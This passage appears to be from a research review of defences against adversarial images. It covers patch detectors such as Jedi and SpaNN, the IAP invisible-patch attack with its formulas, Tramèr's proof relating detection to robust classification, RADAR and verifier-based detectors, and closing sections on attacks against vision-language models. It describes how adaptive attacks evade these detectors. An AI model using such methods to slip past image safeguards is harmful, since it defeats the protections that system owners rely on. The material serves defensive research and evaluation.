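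Naturalistic patches also give up some attack strength to look natural. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, undefended networks had an AP of 71% to 73% against two kinds of naturalistic patch and 37% against a strong ordinary one. The naturalistic patches had about as much high-frequency content as the others, so a frequency test would probably not distinguish naturalistic patches from ordinary ones.

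### Independent tests of Jedi

Zheng and colleagues compared nine defences on 11 object detectors, using 94 patches that hide people. Without a defence, the average AP for people was 31%. Jedi raised this to 59% and ranked seventh, while the best defence reached 77%. Local Gradients Smoothing, which smooths areas where pixel values change sharply, reached 72%, although Jedi had outperformed it in most of the original tests. Jedi compares somewhat better if the attacker adapts, because a smoother patch easily evades gradient smoothing.

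Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025), in *SpaNN*, turned Jedi into an attack detector that runs the network on both the original image and Jedi's repaired version, and flags an attack if the outputs differ. They compared it with their own detector, SpaNN, which marks the most active places in the network's first layer at 20 different thresholds and uses how they cluster to decide whether the image contains a patch.

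The table gives each detector's accuracy in per cent, with Jedi's first. It includes only attacks that changed the network's answer. The test sets had equal numbers of clean and attacked images, so guessing would score 50%.

| Dataset | One patch | Two patches | Four patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 89 / 97 | 83 / 97 | 80 / 97 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90 / 99 | 81 / 99 | 62 / 100 |
| Pascal VOC | 65 / 86 | 62 / 91 | not tested |
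| INRIA | 69 / 90 | 62 / 95 | not tested |

Jedi became less accurate as the number of patches rose. One likely reason is that any patch it misses can be enough to keep the model's answer wrong. The INRIA figures are rough because each is based on only about 60 attacks.

When an attack didn't change the network's answer, Jedi's accuracy was close to 50% in most tests. This follows from its design, because removing a patch that didn't fool the network usually leaves the answer unchanged. The low accuracy matters if the owner wants to be warned of failed attacks. These were common on INRIA, where a single patch fooled the network on only 23% of images.

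Byrd Victorica and colleagues also trained patches to evade SpaNN and found that these often evaded Jedi too, far more often than expected from the original adaptive tests. Part of the drop in Jedi's detection rate comes from how they calculated it, because the rate counted attacks that failed to fool the network, and patches trained to evade SpaNN failed more often.

Jedi has had contradictory results against clothing covered in an adversarial pattern. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) tested four textures, none of them optimised against Jedi, and the protected network's AP was only 5% to 24%. In *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026), two textures cut an undefended network's AP to 0.2% and 6%, but Jedi raised it to 80% and 93%. A whole outfit doesn't have the compact outline that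 Jedi's autoencoder learned, so the result may depend heavily on the settings. Jedi's official code also includes two autoencoders, trained for different attacks.

### A patch that keeps its original texture

An attacker who can edit the image file can make a separate patch for each image instead of one that works everywhere. Dutta and Zhang (2025) do this in *IAP* by altering the pixels already there. Their attack, Invisible Adversarial Patch (IAP), has no fixed limit on the size of the change but tries to put it where people won't notice.

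It begins by giving every possible position a score:

score = Σ (importance to the classifier / visibility of a change), summed over the pixels in the region

The visibility term is low where neighbouring pixels vary a lot, so the attack favours textured areas that also influence the classifier. It then changes each pixel in small steps:

new value = old value × (1 − η · g / visibility)

Here η is the step size and g is the gradient of the attack's loss, averaged over the three colour channels. All three channels of a pixel change by the same factor, so its brightness changes but its basic colour doesn't. For example, a factor of 1.1 turns (100, 60, 40) into (110, 66, 44). The loss also penalises visible changes.

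The patch covers 84 × 84 pixels, 14% of the image. In a test, 28 people, most of whom knew about adversarial examples, picked out the altered image only 4.2% of the time, compared with 94.5% when the attack was PGD confined to a region of the image with a budget of 16/255.

Small pixel changes barely alter the entropy of a textured region. Suppose a window has values spread evenly over 64 grey levels, which gives 6 bits of entropy. If an attack shifts each pixel at random by between −2 and 2 levels, the entropy rises to only about 6.05 bits. The same shifts in a completely flat window would raise the entropy from 0 to 2.3 bits, still far below a threshold such as 6.5. Jedi has no copy of the original image, so it cannot measure these increases and can only check whether the entropy is high.

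Dutta and Zhang tested IAP against Jedi and five other patch defences on ImageNet, with "toaster" as the target class. They made the patches by attacking the undefended ResNet-50 classifier, on which IAP succeeded 99.5% of the time and the 2017 patch 99.1%. The table shows how often each attack still produced "toaster" after the defence.

| Defence | 2017 patch | IAP |
|---|---|---|
| Jedi | 46.8% | 78.6% |
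| Digital Watermarking | 1.4% | 89.8% |
| DiffPAD | 33.2% | 98.6% |
| Jujutsu | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| DIFFender | 35.5% | 99.8% |
| SAC | 2.7% | 100% |

Jedi was the best of the six against IAP and the worst against the ordinary visible patch. It may have done so well against IAP because the attack tends to target textured regions, which Jedi sometimes erases even when they are unaltered. The test also counts any answer other than "toaster" as a failed attack, so the classifier may still have been wrong on some of the 21.4% of images where IAP failed.

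The attack wasn't designed to evade Jedi, so an attacker who knew about Jedi could probably exceed 78.6%. IAP is less of a threat in the physical world, because a printed patch can't match its background from every angle. However, Dutta and Zhang tested printed patches that started from a reference sticker instead of the scene's own pixels, and these fooled the classifier 70% of the time.

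## How robust a detector can be: a proof and recent attempts

Most of the detectors so far either failed against an attacker who knew about them or were never tested against one, but that doesn't rule out a better detector. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that any highly robust detector would also provide a way to label attacked images correctly, which most researchers consider the harder problem.

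Tramèr begins with two hypothetical claims about CIFAR-10. Defence A is a classifier that labels 90% of images correctly under any L∞ change of up to 4/255. Defence B can also reject an image, and it handles 90% of images correctly under changes of up to 8/255. Most researchers would doubt A, because the best classifier at the time reached only about 79% under changes of that size without extra training data. Tramèr's theorem shows that the two claims are equivalent, apart from computing time, even though B sounds more modest because it only has to detect the attack.

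### What counts as robust

The theorem treats the classifier and detector as one system, which answers each image with either a class or a rejection. The system is robust on a natural image x at distance ε if it meets two conditions:

- It gives x itself the correct label.
- It gives every altered image within ε of x the correct label or rejects it.

The first condition excludes a system that rejects everything, and it counts every false alarm as an error. An ordinary classifier can't reject images, so it is robust on x only if it correctly labels every image within that distance of x. The robust accuracy of a system or classifier is the share of natural images on which it is robust.

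According to the theorem, anyone who has a system with a given robust accuracy at distance ε can build an ordinary classifier with at least the same robust accuracy at ε/2. The distance can be L∞, L2 or any other measure that obeys the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route).

### The proof

The new classifier receives an image x̂, which an attacker may have moved up to ε/2 away from a natural image x. It works as follows:

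1. Run the system on x̂. If it returns a class, output that class.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts, and output the class of that image.
3. If the system rejects all of them, output a random class.

Because x̂ is at most ε/2 from x, the ball of radius ε/2 centred on x̂ contains x and lies entirely inside the ball of radius ε centred on x.

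Now suppose the system is robust on x, so it either labels an image in the large ball correctly or rejects it. If it returns a class for x̂ in the first step, that class is correct. If the search in the second step finds an accepted image, that image is in the small ball and so also in the large one, which makes its class correct too. The new classifier never reaches the third step, because x is in the small ball and the system accepts it. The new classifier therefore labels x̂ correctly, whichever change the attacker chose.

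A simple example shows why the distance halves. Suppose the images lie along a line, with x at 0 and ε = 8, and the system labels images from 0 to 2 correctly and rejects those from there to 8. If an attacker moves the image to 4, the classifier searches from 0 to 8 and finds accepted images only between 0 and 2, all correctly labeled. If the attacker moves it to 7, the classifier searches from 3 to 11, and beyond 8 the system may return a wrong class, which the classifier could output.

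Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. The receiver can detect one or two flipped digits, because it takes three flips to turn one codeword into the other, but can correct only one, by choosing the nearer codeword.

Conversely, a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects an image if any other image within ε/2 of it gets a different label. Suppose it accepts x̂, an image within ε of a natural image x. The midpoint between x and x̂ must then have the same label as x̂. The midpoint is also within ε/2 of x, where the classifier is always right, so x̂'s label is correct. However, this detector rejects every natural image that the classifier labels correctly but not robustly, so its accuracy on natural images is only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy.

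### Checking fourteen published detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to compare claims about detectors with the better-tested results for classifiers. Most papers on detectors don't report robust accuracy, so he estimated it from three published error rates:

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (false-positive rate + miss rate + classifier's error rate on natural images)

This estimate is cautious because an image that causes two kinds of error counts twice. For example, Raghuram and colleagues (2021) reported a CIFAR-10 detector that missed at most 19% of attacks with an L2 budget of 4, at a false-positive rate of 20%. The classifier's error rate was 5%, so the robust accuracy was at least 100 − 20 − 19 − 5 = 56%. The theorem then implies that a classifier with 56% robust accuracy exists at an L2 budget of 2, while the best known classifier reached 10% at that budget.

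Twelve of the fourteen detectors implied a classifier better than any that existed. The table shows the results for some of the detectors described in earlier sections.

| Detector | Images | Budget | Claimed accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half the budget (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | L∞ 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| Dropout | CIFAR-10 | L2 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
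| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| *The Odds are Odd* | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | L2 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Principal components | ImageNet | L∞ 10/255 | 76% | 30% |

The last comparison is looser than the others, because Hendrycks and Gimpel tested their detector on Tiny-ImageNet, not the full collection.

Tramèr thinks these figures are high mainly because most of the papers tested only fixed attacks and treated the results as if they covered every attack. Other papers tested adaptive attacks, but probably weak ones. The check can't catch every false claim. *The Odds are Odd* passed it, since 66% is below 79%, but an adaptive attack had already reduced its detection rate to zero.

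Results for certified defences, which come with a proof of robustness, fit the theorem closely. The best certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. At twice those budgets, the figures were 33% and 32%. Tramèr gives this comparison less weight, because unlimited computing time would clearly make certification easier.

### What computing time leaves open

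Under the theorem, a fast and robust detector could exist even if every equally robust classifier were too slow to use. This is because the second step of the construction searches every image in a ball, which for CIFAR-10 has 3,072 dimensions, and no known method can do this reliably when the system is a neural network.

Tramèr doubts that this gap explains the published results. Researchers don't know how to make a classifier more robust by using more computing time on each image. Adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images but does much worse on new ones, which suggests that the main limitation is too little data. The construction uses the detector unchanged and needs no more training data, so a surprisingly strong detector would imply an equally surprising classifier trained on the same data.

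This argument is based on experience rather than proof. Researchers have constructed artificial problems in which robust classification requires enormous computing power. Tramèr replies that people seem to recognise photographs quickly and robustly, so classifying photographs robustly probably doesn't require that much computing power. He adds that many of the detectors are simple statistical tests, which makes an accidental breakthrough less likely.

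The theorem doesn't cover adversarial patches either, because the measure of their size violates the triangle inequality. A patch's size is the number of neighbouring pixels it covers. Adding one small patch in the top-left corner and then another in the bottom-right takes two small steps, but a single patch that made both changes would have to cover almost the whole image. The theorem's limit therefore doesn't apply to the results for Jedi and other patch detectors.

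### Training a detector on attacks against itself

The most direct answer to adaptive attacks is to train on them. Lapid and colleagues call their version RADAR, for Robust Adversarial Detection via Adversarial Retraining. It adapts the adversarial training of classifiers to the detector:

minimise over the detector's parameters: the average of max [ classifier's loss + detector's loss ]

The maximum is over all perturbations within the budget. In practice, Lapid and colleagues searched for it with orthogonal gradient descent instead of the plain sum.

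On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 16/255, retraining cut that attack's success rate from an average of 84% to at most 5% for each of the six detectors. The detectors also recognised attacks on classifiers not used in their training, mostly with an AUC of 0.99 or more. One detector became worse at recognising ordinary attacks, with its AUC for PGD on ImageNet falling from 1.00 to 0.95.

RADAR leaves the classifier unchanged, but its detector still rejects 5% of natural images, and Tramèr's definition counts those rejections as errors. The usual trade-off between robustness and accuracy can therefore reappear as false alarms. For certain artificial tasks, Tsipras and colleagues had proved that any classifier with high accuracy on natural inputs must have low robust accuracy at some distance ε. By Tramèr's theorem, the same limit applies to a system with a detector at 2ε. (The paper prints ε/2 here,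 but the theorem gives 2ε.)

### What RADAR's results would imply

RADAR's CIFAR-10 results suit Tramèr's check because they use the same norm and images as the main leaderboard, at exactly twice its budget. The strongest of the six systems had a classifier error rate of 5.8% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and no attacks succeeded against it, so its robust accuracy was at least 89% at 16/255. The weakest had a classifier error rate of 7.6%, and 6% of the selective attacks succeeded, so its robust accuracy was at least 81%.

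If these figures hold against every attack, they imply that a classifier could reach 81% to 89% robust accuracy at 8/255. The top CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench has 73.7% at that budget, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June 2026. The record in 2021 was about 66%, so RADAR would imply an improvement over the current record about one to two times as large as the gain of the previous five years. The RobustBench leader also trained on an extra 300 million synthetic images, while RADAR used only the dataset's own training images.

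RADAR's high resistance to attack is more likely due to a weak attack than a breakthrough, because success rates against it generally fell as the budget grew, when they should have risen. In a comparison of detectors, RADAR resisted 99.2% of orthogonal attacks at a budget of 0.01 and 99.8% at the larger budget of 8/255. Resistance for ContraNet, an earlier detector, fell as expected, from 93.7% to 89.8%.

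The attack's step size may have contributed. Lapid and colleagues used steps of 0.03, nearly half the total budget of 0.063. Steps that large can jump over the small regions where an image fools both models, especially after retraining has shrunk those regions.

A slightly stronger attack would remove the conflict. If a better search raised the success rate at 16/255 to 17%, the highest found at any budget, the implied accuracy would be 70% to 72%, slightly below the current record. RADAR could therefore be a real improvement even if its near-perfect scores are wrong.

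### A verifier trained with activation signatures

Vashagh and Razavi-Far report much weaker results for their detector in *Learning to Verify*, published in November 2026, but these are easier to believe. Their detector is a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier and then trains on attacked images. Its score for an image is

1 − (the verifier's probability for the class that the classifier chose)

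If the classifier labels an image "dog" and the verifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.8. Each class has its own threshold, and about 5% of natural images score above it.

The "signature" in the paper's title describes how the classifier's internal values, or activations, usually look for natural images of one class. To build it, Vashagh and Razavi-Far take the activations from eight late layers. For each class, they choose up to 256 that best distinguish natural images of that class from attacked images that the classifier wrongly puts there. They record the median μ and the typical spread ρ of each chosen activation. The distance of an image from the signature is

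d = average of h( (a − μ) / ρ )

where a is the image's own activation. The function h(q) is q²/2 when q is between −1 and 1, and |q| − ½ outside that range, so one extreme activation can't dominate the average. An activation half a spread from the median contributes 0.125, and one three spreads away contributes 2.5.

The signature's only purpose is to make the training attacks harder to recognise. For an image with true class y and a wrong target class r, the attack minimises

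(classifier's loss for r) − (verifier's loss for y) + 0.05 · G

The first term makes the classifier output r, and the second stops the verifier from recognizing y. G is a penalty that grows when the image's activations don't resemble those of a natural member of r or aren't distinct enough from those of other classes. The verifier then learns to give the attacked image its original label. After training, the detector no longer needs the signatures.

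The table shows the results of attacks on the classifier and verifier together. The detection rates are for 5% false positives. "Passed" is the bypass rate, the share of successful attacks that the finished detector accepted. The detection and bypass rates don't quite add up to 100%, probably because the finished detector uses a separate threshold for each class.

| Images | PGD: caught | PGD: passed | C&W-style: caught | C&W-style: passed |
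|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 38.8% | 57.2% | 2.7% | 95.6% |
| SVHN | 41.7% | 56.9% | 2.4% | 94.5% |
| STL-10 | 46.9% | 51.3% | 62.0% | 37.6% |

Two other L∞ attacks, absent from the verifier's training, gave almost the same results as PGD. By contrast, attacks aimed directly at four simpler detectors evaded them 97% to 100% of the time. Those detectors used the classifier's confidence, a similar score computed from all its raw outputs, the Mahalanobis distance, and a logistic regression on activations.

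The results for the C&W-style attack vary so much partly because its L2 budget was 3.0 for every dataset. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 or SVHN image by 8/255, the PGD attack's limit, gives an L2 norm of 1.74, so the C&W-style attack could make larger changes, measured in L2, than PGD could. The same change to a 96 × 96 STL-10 image has an L2 norm of 5.2. If the STL-10 images kept their full size, as the longer running time suggests, the C&W-style attack was limited to smaller changes than PGD on that dataset.

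The signatures did not help detection. Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained another verifier the same way but without the G term, and attacked it just as directly. On CIFAR-10, its AUC under PGD was 83.2%, compared with 79.1% for the full version, and it let through 51.1% of attacks instead of 57.2%. On SVHN, the AUC was 85.5% without signatures and 80.5% with them. Signatures did make the verifier more accurate on natural images. Training on adaptive attacks produced the gain in detection; without it, the AUC on CIFAR-10 was only 1%.

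One possible reason is that the G term makes the training attack imitate a signature as well as fool the verifier. An attacker at test time doesn't need to imitate the signature, because the finished detector doesn't check it. The extra goal probably makes the training attack worse at fooling the verifier, which then learns from easier examples.

Tramèr's check gives no reason to doubt this result. On CIFAR-10, the classifier's error rate was 7.0%, the false-positive rate 5.6% and the bypass rate 57.2%. These add up to about 70%, so the system's robust accuracy was at least 30% at 8/255. This implies that a classifier with 30% robust accuracy at 4/255 exists, which is plausible because classifiers had already reached 79% in 2021.

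This kind of detection is also much less robust than the best classifiers. Since more than half of the attacks got past the verifier, the system's robust accuracy can't be much above 43% at 8/255. The leading classifier on RobustBench reaches 73.7% at the same perturbation limit without rejecting any images. It also labels 93.7% of natural CIFAR-10 images correctly, slightly more than the ordinary classifier that the verifier protects. But it's a much larger network and needed far more training data, so the verifier may still suit an owner who can't replace the classifier.

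### Two more tests from 2026

*GraphRectify*, published by Vashagh and Razavi-Far in October 2026, reuses a detector when its owner replaces the classifier. The reused detector's AUC averaged 0.877 over four attacks on both models, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch on the new classifier. Its AUC was 0.836 against FGSM, a single-step attack, but 0.912 against an attack with 100 steps. A longer search should evade the detector at least as well as one step, so the iterative attacks probably missed many images that would have fooled both models.

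Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, tested detectors that measure how far an image's internal features lie from those of natural images. He used unusual adversarial images, changed so much that people could no longer recognise them, though the classifier still gave them their original labels. On CIFAR-10, a Mahalanobis detector flagged all of them. When he changed the attack's objective to include a small penalty for that distance, detection fell to zero and at least 99% of the attacks still succeeded.

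The same approach evaded all the other versions of the Mahalanobis detector that Borji tried, including one fitted to data the attacker had not used. A different kind of detector, which compares each image with its nearest neighbours, had never flagged the images in the first place. Borji's attacker had an easier task than usual, because it could make large changes and did not need to alter the label. But Vashagh and Razavi-Far found much the same with faint perturbations: every direct attack on their simplified Mahalanobis detector evaded it on CIFAR-10.

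### Images aimed at vision-language models

Changes to an image's frequencies can also mislead vision-language models, which many current AI systems use to process images. In *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) altered the spectra of real and generated images without visible effect. The changes affected five models' captions and their judgements about whether images were real.

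A search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no test of a frequency, pixel-pattern or image-entropy detector on adversarial images aimed at vision-language models. Recent detectors mostly rely on the model's own responses. *VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) crops, blurs, masks and compresses each image in ten ways and compares the model's internal descriptions of the results. This first stage lets about 95% of natural images through. For images that don't pass, the model writes captions for all the versions, and if the captions disagree too much, a language model combines them into one. The three attacks tested targeted the vision-language models, not the detector.

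The closest match is *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, another paper from Vashagh and Razavi-Far. Its detector uses 43 measurements, including a type of entropy, to protect models like CLIP, which score how well an image fits a sentence. Such a model can classify an image by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a ship".

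The detector compares the image with a separate set of general descriptions in seven categories. It records how strongly the image matches each category and how evenly the matches are spread, measured by entropy. It also measures how similar descriptions score, how far the scores are from those of natural images, and how much they change when the image is slightly shifted or blurred. A small network then combines all 43 measurements.

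The paper doesn't test entropy alone. One CIFAR-10 image had an entropy of 1.92, almost the maximum of 1.95 for seven categories (in natural logarithms), so any signal must lie in very small differences. Using only the category measurements, which include entropy, the detector caught 74% of PGD images on CIFAR-10 at a 5% false positive rate.

A simpler test used the model's highest class probability, which is closely related to prediction entropy. Against attacks not designed to evade it, its AUC ranged from 58% to almost 100%, depending on the dataset, model and attack. For C&W, it was 58% to 74% on STL-10 but at least 98% on Tiny-ImageNet. Prediction entropy gives similarly inconsistent results with ordinary classifiers.

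The full detector did better against attacks that didn't take it into account, with AUCs from 91% to 99.9%. When the attacker also targeted the detector, the detector's average AUC was 79.3% on CIFAR-10 and 83.8% on STL-10. Four detectors based on distances between internal features averaged 65% to 75% in the same kind of test. The paper doesn't report detection rates at a fixed threshold for these attacks. In *Learning to Verify*, detectors with similar AUCs had detection rates below 50%.
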